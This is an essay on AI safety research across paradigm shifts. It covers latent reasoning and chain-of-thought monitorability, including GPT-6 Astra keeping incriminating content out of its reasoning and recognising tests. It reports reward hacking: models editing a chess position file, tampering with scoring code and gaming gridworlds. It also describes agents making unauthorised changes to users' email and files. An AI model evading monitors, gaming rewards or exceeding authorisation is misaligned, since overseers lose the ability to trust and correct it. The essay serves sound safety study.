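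Latent reasoning removes or relaxes this limit. In COCONUT, a method Meta researchers introduced in 2024, the model can feed its activations directly into the next pass instead of choosing a word first. A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, runs the same layers several times before it chooses a word. Both let the model do more calculation between written words.

Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a way to measure the difference, refining an idea from Google DeepMind. The measure is the longest chain of calculations, each depending on the one before, that never passes through readable text. For a standard transformer it is roughly

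number of layers × (4 log₂ width + log₂ length + 17)

with both logarithms rounded up. Width is the number of values in a layer's activations, and length is the number of words or word fragments the model can take in. These are the results for an invented model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a length of 131,072:

| Design | Longest unwritten chain |
|---|---|
| Reasons in words | 5,160 steps |
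| Runs all its layers twice before each word | 10,320 steps |
| Takes 1,000 latent steps in a row | 5.16 million steps |

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found no openly available model that reasons in writing and exceeds about 17,000 steps. Writing more doesn't add to the number of steps, because every word interrupts the chain of steps. Looping is harder to judge than COCONUT, because a 60-layer model that runs twice is about as deep as an ordinary 120-layer model, but a developer can keep adding loops.

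Engineers can calculate this number before training starts, so it is useful for deciding what to build. But it covers only the architecture, and training can make written reasoning misleading or unreadable without changing the number. Redwood Research also acknowledges flaws in the measure, which gives a high figure to two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It considers Kimi K3's figure somewhat concerning, but attributes DeepSeek-V4-Pro's to a fault in its own definition, because that model's extra steps do very little.

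### The 2025 warning and attempts to decode latent reasoning

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (2025) described monitoring models' written reasoning as a new and fragile opportunity for safety. They recommended that developers use it alongside other methods, since it misses some misbehaviour, and consider how their design decisions would affect it. They counted architectures that reason in latent form among the threats to this kind of monitoring.

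OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that reading a model's chain of thought was substantially more effective than watching only its actions and final answers in almost every setting tested. Models that reasoned at greater length tended to be easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could sometimes perform as well as a larger one and be easier to monitor, although it needed more computing power.

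If reasoning becomes latent, a monitor has to translate activations into words. In 2025, researchers tried this on Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion weights. They applied methods related to the tuned lens while the model did arithmetic and found little sign of readable intermediate steps. What they could read also depended heavily on which layer of the loop they examined and which lens they used. These lenses ran on the new architecture but did not produce a usable substitute for written reasoning.

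A newer technique, the natural language autoencoder, trains a model to describe activations in ordinary sentences. Redwood Research does not count this text as readable reasoning if training has strongly optimised it to carry information about the activations. Such training could turn the words into a code that reads like English but means something else. The descriptions may still help investigators, but someone has to check them against the model's behaviour, whereas a transformer's written steps are usually part of the calculation.

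### Astra and the state of monitoring in late 2026

No leading model of late 2026 is publicly known to reason mainly in latent form. The closest case is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, writes that OpenAI used recurrent depth in part of Astra's architecture but limited it to keep the reasoning legible. Several experts Kahn spoke to worried less about Astra than about the precedent, because other companies might take the approach further. Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, reports that OpenAI disputed the original account of a technique that made Astra's reasoning less transparent. The company said Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that this was unintentional and its thinking was not moving into a hidden layer.

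The most specific defence came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who said that leading models, including Astra, have a depth of calculation within a factor of two of GPT-4's, according to 吕 (2026), in *OpenAI新模型陷入失控争议，首席科学家回应*, a Chinese news report on the dispute. That rules out the thousandfold increase of fully latent reasoning, but the change could still be meaningful, because Redwood Research estimates that even doubling depth through loops would equal years of ordinary growth. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that Pachocki was also one of the researchers behind the 2025 warning. That paper asked developers to evaluate and report how well their models can be monitored.

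OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model still produces a long chain of thought but is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides messages inside innocent-looking text, which suggests that it can evade monitors mainly on tasks that need little reasoning.

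The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests leading models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

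One of these properties is how much a model can do without writing anything. AISI gave models mathematics problems without letting them write out any working, and rated each problem by how long a strong competition student would need. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Astra could solve problems that take such a student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model could solve ones that take about 6 minutes. AISI also told models to leave certain content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words.

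*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used a wider set of tasks and separately estimated the horizon at 15 to 40 minutes, though it could be as low as 8 minutes or as high as an hour. The estimate is imprecise because Astra solved nearly all the tasks. The same researchers had earlier predicted that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra improved most on tasks that require many dependent steps, as one would expect from greater depth.

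That pattern is consistent with looping as the cause but does not prove it, and researchers disagree. Tomek Korbak, the first author of the 2025 warning and then a researcher at OpenAI, attributed Astra's lower monitorability to its greater intelligence rather than its architecture, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. Redwood Research thinks the public evidence is consistent with extra depth contributing significantly.

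OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, found evidence for both explanations. Models do more reasoning without writing it down when their basic text prediction improves, and also after some architecture changes. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of the first effect. That effect would weaken monitoring even if nobody changed the architecture again. Outsiders could separate the two causes by comparing a looped and an unlooped model that predict text equally well, but only the developers can run that comparison on the leading models.

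Chain-of-thought monitoring has been losing some of its value even without a complete change of paradigm, because models can now solve hard problems with less written reasoning.

### Whether test scores mean the same thing

Even behavioural evaluations, which seem the safest of the four methods, sometimes need more than a model's text. Many multiple-choice tests compare the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers, and Paulo and colleagues measured steering this way. A diffusion model may supply only the estimate described above, which can fall further below the true value for one answer than for another. The model's score could then change even if it would write the same text.

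Scores can also lose their meaning when evaluators use written reasoning to interpret behaviour. OpenAI counts how often a model's chain of thought mentions how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored. Six days after releasing Astra, the company revised the report to stress that the measure covers only what a model writes down.

In an invented example, one model considers its graders in 20 per cent of tasks and writes that down in 90 per cent of those, so it scores 18 per cent. A second model considers them in 30 per cent of tasks but writes that down in only 40 per cent of those, so it scores 12 per cent. The second model's lower score makes it look better, even though it considers its graders more often.

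In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This may well be a real improvement, since Astra also did better on tests of staying within its authorised scope. But OpenAI's internal monitoring covers chains of thought as well as actions. If the simulation's flags also depended partly on written reasoning, a model with less visible reasoning would receive fewer of them. OpenAI warns that the absence of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings, and that the model's awareness of being tested limits what the results show.

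An accurate measurement can mislead when the thing tested differs from what goes into service. This happened with the Comet, because earlier pressure tests had strengthened its test fuselage. Scores based only on a model's actions, such as whether it deleted a file without permission, are easier to compare across architectures. But the comparison still fails if one model is better than another at recognising a test.

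The most direct check would be to train two architectures on the same data, give them the same evaluations and see whether equal scores predict equal behaviour in ordinary use. Mamba and BTLM are close to such a pair, but Paulo and colleagues used them to test interpretability methods, not whether evaluations predict later behaviour.

### Small models with much in common

The interpretability and preference-training experiments used models with at most about 8 billion weights. Small models take little compute to retrain and are easy to inspect, but they may lack the abilities that make alignment difficult. A 3-billion-weight model that gives false answers whenever it reads the name Bob does so because researchers trained it to. A more capable model with its own reasons to mislead might store the truth in a form that is harder for researchers to extract.

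All of these models learn from large collections of human text by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce errors. Mamba and BTLM learned from the same collection. Sharing a collection makes the comparison fairer, but it may also explain why the same probes work on both, since similar data and training could produce similar internal patterns in different architectures.

The choice of methods probably helped too. Researchers tend to try a method on a new architecture when they can see how it would run there, and the three methods Paulo and colleagues chose all rely on a residual stream, which both kinds of model have. A model without a residual stream would be a much harder test for steering than Mamba was.

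## What AI safety research kept from its last paradigm switch, and forecasts for the next

Mamba and diffusion language models are closely related to the transformer, and AI safety researchers have already been through a larger change than a switch to either would be. Until about 2020, many of them studied agents that learned by trial and error to play games or move simulated robots. Then language models became the most capable systems. Language models also did a different job from those agents, so the comparison with the switch from tubes to transistors is loose, but this is the only switch of its size the field has experienced.

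### Horses, cars and nine assumptions

Jon Gauthier's 2018 warning about paradigms used horses as its example. New York in the 1890s had more than a hundred thousand of them, and their manure blew about as dust, washed through the streets in the rain and attracted flies that spread typhoid. Fewer horses would have stalled the city's growth, so a sensible engineer would have worked on clearing up the manure. Then cars replaced the horses, which made that work irrelevant and brought new dangers, such as exhaust fumes, that nobody studying horses could have foreseen.

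Gauthier thought the same could happen to AI safety research in two ways. A problem might disappear, as manure did, or it might persist, as collisions did, while the old solutions became useless. Gauthier gave airbags and stop lights as examples of modern protections unlike anything from the horse era. The stop light example is mistaken, because London had a gas-lit signal for horse-drawn traffic in 1868. Unlike an airbag, which has to be built into a car, a signal works for any vehicle whose driver can see it and stop.

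Gauthier also listed nine features of machine learning that seemed permanent, and expected most of them to be obsolete within decades. Eight years later, most still hold:

| Assumption in 2018 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Developers train a system first and deploy it afterwards | Mostly holds, though agents can keep notes and look things up |
| Reinforcement learning, in discrete steps, is a standard way to train agents | Holds, and developers now train reasoning models this way |
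| Training examples come independently from an unchanging source | Holds roughly for text, less well for agents whose actions affect what they see next |
| An agent chooses from a fixed list of actions | Holds only technically, because a fixed vocabulary can spell out any program |
| The designer specifies what each action does | Fails for agents that can run commands on a computer |
| Systems learn through many small adjustments guided by gradients | Holds |
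| A model consists of a fixed set of adjustable numbers | Holds |
| Systems work on separate tasks or objectives | Weaker, because one model does many jobs |
| Probability theory is the framework for learning | Partly holds, since language models still predict probabilities |

This doesn't refute Gauthier, who allowed decades. Most of the listed assumptions survived, but the list hardly reflects the change that most affected safety research, which was in the systems researchers needed to make safe. The agents of 2018 usually started with no knowledge and learned one task from rewards. A language model is first trained on an enormous amount of text, so before it starts a task it already has information about what a vase is and that people dislike broken ones.

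Gauthier's example of a problem that might vanish was how to specify rewards for complicated tasks. The problem remains, and the main method for dealing with it came from the old paradigm.

### Preference training

In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to train agents towards goals that nobody could write as a formula. They showed people pairs of short video clips, for instance of a simulated robot attempting a backflip, and asked which was better. A second model learned to give each clip a score r that explained the choices, on the assumption that

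P(people prefer A to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, people should choose A about 73 per cent of the time. The agent then learned to earn high scores. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach the backflip, and the method also worked on several Atari games.

Developers of chatbots use essentially the same formula, with r as the score of a written answer. They had to add a safeguard, however. The robot started with no skills, so training could not spoil any. A language model already writes fluently, and the pursuit of a high score can ruin that. Developers therefore subtract a penalty from answers that training has made much more likely:

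training reward = r(answer) − β × log[p_new(answer) / p_old(answer)]

With β = 0.1, an answer that has become 20 times as likely loses about 0.3 points.

A weakness of the method carried over too. Both before and after the switch, some systems learned to win approval from the people judging them instead of doing the job well. In one of the 2017 experiments, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because the model flattered users too much.

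Preference training requires outputs that people can compare and a model that training can adjust, and neither requirement is specific to robots. The method also made money by helping turn models that only continued a text into assistants that followed instructions, so companies had their own reasons to make it work.

### Reward hacking and the safety gridworlds

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, used an imaginary cleaning robot to explain reward hacking, or earning a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess might disable its own vision. Language models have since done comparable things. In 2025 researchers reported that some reasoning models, told to beat a strong chess program, edited the file that recorded the position. That year the evaluation group METR also found leading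 models tampering with the code that timed or scored their work.

DeepMind researchers built small tests for such problems in 2017. Their AI Safety Gridworlds are nine environments in which an agent moves around a grid. In some, the agent receives a visible reward, and a hidden score measures what the designer really wanted. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted all nine to text and tested four language models on them. The models saw the grid and their possible moves, but their instructions did not mention the goal or any safety rule.

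In one environment, the shortest route crosses a forbidden tile. Crossing it always lowers the hidden score by 30 points, but it lowers the visible reward only when a supervisor is present, which is half the time. All four models had a much higher visible reward than hidden score. GPT-5-mini, for example, averaged a visible reward of 28.1 and a hidden score of 13.4.

This gap has a simpler explanation than reward hacking, which is how Çağatan and Zhao interpret it. An agent that always crosses the tile, whether or not the supervisor is there, will have a gap of about 30 × ½ = 15 points, and the four gaps were between 13.5 and 17.1. An agent that exploited the supervisor's absence would behave differently when the supervisor was there, but these models took the short route either way.

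The evidence is better in an environment where the agent waters tomatoes and can reach a spot from which they all appear watered. GPT-5-mini earned a visible reward of 13.3 there, but its hidden score was 3.4.

A good score can also mislead. In an environment that tests whether an agent avoids being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got about the highest possible hidden score, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile that switches it off for an object to collect. The gridworlds were meant as minimal checks, on the grounds that an agent that fails in such a simple place is unlikely to be safe in a complicated one. That inference is weaker for language models, because they may fail or pass by misreading a symbol.

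Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion weights, directly on the visible reward. The visible reward rose, but the hidden score did not improve and sometimes fell. Using larger models or prompts that encouraged exploration did not solve this. Çağatan and Zhao think this happened partly because the models were competent enough to quickly find a strategy that earned some reward, and they stuck to it before discovering a safer one. An agent that starts with random moves is less likely to settle so early. If they are right, reward hacking still occurs after the paradigm switch, but with an additional cause.

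### Side effects

The cleaning robot in the 2016 paper might also knock over a vase that was in its way if nobody had told it to avoid vases. Researchers hoped to prevent such side effects without listing everything an agent should leave alone. Barnett found only four papers to review from the first five years of this work. Progress then sped up, mainly because of a paper by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues and another by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Krakovna's measure, relative reachability, penalises an agent for making states of the world harder to reach. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Krakovna discussed how hard it is to define a side effect at all.

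Turner's method, attainable utility preservation, measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve a range of other goals, compared with doing nothing. In simplified form,

penalty(action) = sum over all goals i of |Q_i(action) − Q_i(nothing)|

where Q_i is how well the agent could go on to achieve goal i.

In one of the gridworlds, a box blocks the agent's way. Pushing it into a corner, where it gets stuck, earns 45 points. Pushing it sideways takes longer and earns 43. To illustrate with invented values, suppose the agent could score 10, 8 and 6 on three other goals if it did nothing. Pushing the box into the corner changes these scores to 10, 3 and 2, a penalty of 9. Pushing it sideways changes them to 10, 7 and 6, a penalty of 1. If the agent subtracts half the penalty from its reward, the corner push is worth 40.5 and the sideways push 42.5. The agent therefore pushes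 the box sideways, even though its original reward has no term for the box.

Turner worked on such methods until 2022, and judged in 2024 that they had not yet mattered for advanced AI. Turner had expected advanced AI to come from robotics and agents trained by reward. In Turner's view, a robot built on a language model might break vases through clumsiness, but would be unlikely to do so by taking "clean the room" too literally. Perhaps people could just ask an AI agent to check with them before doing anything drastic. A DeepMind researcher who had also worked on these measures agreed that they were not very useful for alignment, apart from clearing up confusion, and had stopped working on them too.

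Knowing not to break a vase doesn't help a model with an unfamiliar box. Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, gave the box problem to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. When simply told to reach the target, both usually pushed the box into the corner. In another version, the models received a warning after each dangerous move and could write rules for themselves between rounds. Within three rounds of three attempts each, both typically took the detour. When they reflected on the reward alone, they kept pushing the box into the corner. The method's weakness is that the warnings came from a program with access to the hidden score, and real users have no source as reliable.

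Side effects are also common in more realistic work. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2 per cent of runs, the model sent or changed something the user had not authorised. This was most common when the request was ambiguous, such as a request to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email when two emails had that title. The models had instructions to ask a question in such cases, but they acted without asking in 38.8 per cent of the ambiguous tasks. On the other tasks, the rate of unauthorised changes was 8.4 per cent.

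Simply asking the agent to check works only some of the time. A stricter policy of confirming actions cut violations by 52 to 71 per cent in three models, but their task completion rates also fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. That gives companies a reason not to adopt the policy, whereas preference training improved the product.

In *VeriHarm-Bench*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) found side effects in programming too. One of their tasks asks for a script that appends one file to another without adding the same text again if it is run twice. One agent's script met this requirement by emptying the source file, which the user had never asked it to change. On average, leading agents completed 95 per cent of the 150 tasks, but only 37 per cent without causing the specific harm being tested for. Chen and colleagues built the tasks by searching for requests on which weaker agents did damage,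 so the figures show that stronger agents often cause the same damage, but not how often agents cause harm in ordinary work.

The problem of side effects survived the switch, but the solution mostly didn't. Turner's penalty relies on Q-values, which a computer can work out for a small gridworld but nobody can work out for an office full of emails. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) revives the penalty for language-model agents by replacing the Q-values with scores from other models or simple checks.

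Some of the earlier thinking seems to have been forgotten. *Task Success Is Not Enough* has 40 references, none of them to the earlier papers on side effects. Its test relies on a list, written for each task, of the changes the user has authorised. Such lists are a good way to score a test, but Krakovna and Turner were trying to avoid them because nobody can write them for everything an agent might do. Researchers who don't know that work may have to rediscover this problem.

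### Two less certain cases

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's goals from their behaviour. For example, a robot might learn what matters in a kitchen by watching someone cook. Chatbot developers mostly asked people to judge answers instead, and their models had already learned a good deal about human wishes from text. But training on these judgments, known as preference training, keeps a central idea of the older method. It also infers hidden values from human choices and allows for people sometimes choosing the worse option.

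Researchers disagree about how much interpretability work carried over to transformers. Chris Olah's team had previously studied networks that process images. Some think it had to start again almost from nothing, while others think it made quick progress because it brought ideas with it, such as looking for circuits, which are small groups of connected units that do one job together. Both views may be partly right. A detailed map of how one network recognises a dog's head is no use for understanding a network that processes text, but experience in making such maps could well help.

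### Would research on language models help with something else?

One alignment researcher, who was planning to work on language models, first asked whether the work would still be useful if the first AI able to take over the world were of another kind. The researcher defined language models broadly, as systems that learn from a large body of data by gradient descent and then get further training. By that definition, the recurrent and diffusion models in the architecture experiments are all language models. The alternatives include:

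- systems that gain most of their abilities by adding to a memory while in use
- hybrids of neural networks and explicit symbolic rules
- systems that learn to pursue goals before they learn much about the world.

The researcher concluded that much of the work would transfer directly. Developers could run the same behavioural evaluations on the new system. Sparse autoencoders and similar tools might transfer because any general AI should need only a small part of its knowledge at a time, so researchers could still study the few parts that are active. They could also repeat experiments, such as training the new system to have a hidden objective and seeing whether another team can find it. The researcher conceded that work on chains of thought would transfer poorly.

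Language models could also help indirectly, because they will probably take part in building their successors. Trustworthy models could monitor the new systems and do some of the safety research, but misaligned ones might sabotage the development work or pass their own goals on to the new systems.

The same researcher raised four objections. An evaluation that reliably detects flattery in language models might predict nothing about a system that generalises differently. A hidden objective that researchers deliberately train into a model may not resemble one that arises naturally. The new system might be better at recognising tests. Well-aligned language models might also speed up the construction of dangerous successors.

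The 2026 gridworld results support the first of these objections. Researchers were able to convert the 2017 tests to text and run them on language models, but the scores no longer meant what they had meant for the original agents.

A more pessimistic view is that alignment has a central unsolved problem, and progress on smaller problems within one paradigm is unlikely to carry over to whichever paradigm solves it. *Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?* reports a conversation in which an alignment researcher, named only as John, guessed that the field was "maybe 3" paradigms away from the right one.

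In another exchange on this question, the more optimistic side pointed out that medicine, computer chess and many other fields advance mainly through small improvements that combine well. Even a new architecture such as Mamba can keep many parts of earlier ones. The more pessimistic side replied that those fields had already solved their central problem. The optimists answered that people often don't notice when a field has done so, as many didn't with deep learning.

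They disagreed mainly about what would happen if AI took over most alignment research before the paradigm changed. The optimists thought people could hand over the work once they had good evidence of an AI's judgement, even if they didn't understand the next paradigm themselves. They thought careful use of present methods might reduce the risk of handing over to a superintelligent AI to perhaps 25 per cent. The pessimists feared that the AI would produce research that looked good but failed when applied to later AIs, and that people wouldn't be able to tell unless they understood what carries over to the new paradigm.

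A mechanical engineer in the discussion said that when a company designs something new, such as a surgical robot, the hardest part is usually working out the requirements, and that even a perfect design is wrong if it meets the wrong requirements. Leveson reached a similar conclusion about software accidents. If alignment researchers are still working out the requirements, many small improvements might not add up to a solution.

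In the last switch, preference training began as the solution to a subproblem, how to reward an agent without a formula, and became a standard part of the new paradigm. Side-effect penalties also addressed a subproblem but were mostly abandoned. Each side therefore has one good example, and two cases are too few to show which outcome is more common. Reward hacking shows that preference training has also not solved the central problem, if there is one.

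### Looking for principles that last

Some researchers try to find results general enough to outlast the current paradigm. A favourite example is Emmy Noether's 1918 theorem that each symmetry in the laws of physics implies a conserved quantity. If the laws stay the same over time, for instance, energy is conserved. The principle carried over to quantum mechanics, although her proof, which was for classical physics, did not. Such principles also helped physicists find the new theory, because it had to be consistent with them.

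The advice for alignment is to keep using present methods but prefer results that are simple and general. That is reasonable, but the last switch suggests it is incomplete. Turner's penalty was about as simple and general as a safety method can be, and it still fell out of use because nobody could calculate it for the new systems. The warning that an agent will exploit a badly chosen reward requires no calculation and lasted much better, but it doesn't show how to prevent the problem. Researchers who want a method to last should ask what information it needs and whether they could get that information from a different kind of AI.

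### When the next paradigm might arrive

People who doubt that language models can match human intelligence often conclude that human-level AI is a long way off. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay from 2026, accepts the doubt for the sake of argument and disputes the conclusion. It uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted t years will probably last about as long again. One common version is

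P(it lasts at least s more years) = t / (t + s)

A paradigm that has lasted t years would have a 25 per cent chance of ending within the next t/3 years. The transformer appeared nine years before the essay, so there would be a 25 per cent chance of an equally important advance within three years. Modern deep learning dates from about 2010, so there would be the same chance of an advance of that size within about five years. The essay's median estimates are nine years for an advance as important as the transformer and sixteen for one as important as deep learning.

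The only fact about AI in this calculation is a date, and the answer depends heavily on which date is used. The essay also lists reasoning in written steps, from 2024, as a landmark. Counting from then gives a 25 per cent chance of a comparable advance within eight months. Counting from the multilayer networks of 1967 gives the same chance within about 20 years. A forecast of the next paradigm therefore means little unless it specifies how big a change counts. A change matters for safety mainly if it removes something that a safety method depends on, and even a small change to an architecture can do that.

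*New Paradigms Won't Save You* also argues that a new paradigm would cause little delay. Developers took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, but they spent most of that time building larger models, and they now have the computing power already. While language models keep improving with scale, leading companies have little reason to take a risk on another approach. If scaling stopped helping, the essay predicts a few months of confusion while companies tried alternatives, and then continued progress.

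If this is right, safety researchers would have very little time to learn how a new kind of system fails, because a large model of that kind could reach hundreds of millions of users within months of its first successful test. Airlines, by contrast, could draw on years of military experience with jets.

A gradual change would give safety researchers more time, as happened with aircraft engine controls. Leading models have so far changed one part at a time, with recurrent layers in Kimi K3 and looped layers in GPT-6 Astra. Google demonstrated an experimental diffusion language model in 2025. All of these models still learn mainly from text.

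Other proposals would change more. Gary Marcus expects deep learning to be combined with something else. Yann LeCun, who left Meta in late 2025 to found a company, thinks the first human-level AI may use deep learning but won't be a language model. He favours world models, which learn to predict how a situation will develop, using an abstract internal representation instead of words. A world model might have no written reasoning to monitor, but people could still compare the results of its actions, as they did with the simulated backflips.

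### Current methods and their precedents

Each method in the table depends on something a new paradigm could remove. The historical cases suggest what to check, but we can't use them to predict which methods will fail.

| Method | What it depends on | What would break it | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training | People or other models can judge the outputs, and training can make the better ones more likely | Outputs too complicated to judge | Life testing, which carried over from tubes to transistors but needed new knowledge of how parts fail |
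| Interpretability | Concepts correspond to stable patterns in parts of the model that researchers can examine | A design without those parts, or one that mixes many concepts in a single memory | Tracing code to requirements, which engineers can still do for a neural network's code but which reveals little about its behaviour |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | Hard reasoning has to pass through readable text | Latent reasoning, or more reasoning between written words | Small differences between analog reactor parts, which kept them from all failing at once until identical software removed the protection |
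| Behavioural evaluation | Behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use | A system that recognises tests or generalises differently | The Comet's fatigue test, on a fuselage that earlier pressure tests had strengthened |
| Oversight of one AI by another | The overseer notices the other system's mistakes | Shared training that gives both the same blind spots | Knight and Leveson's 27 programs, which failed together far more often than independence predicted |
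| Limits on what an agent can do without approval | A separate mechanism blocks the action, whatever the model's reasoning | Ways of acting that the mechanism doesn't cover, or users who approve everything | The Therac-20's independent circuits, which stopped the beam even when the software was wrong |
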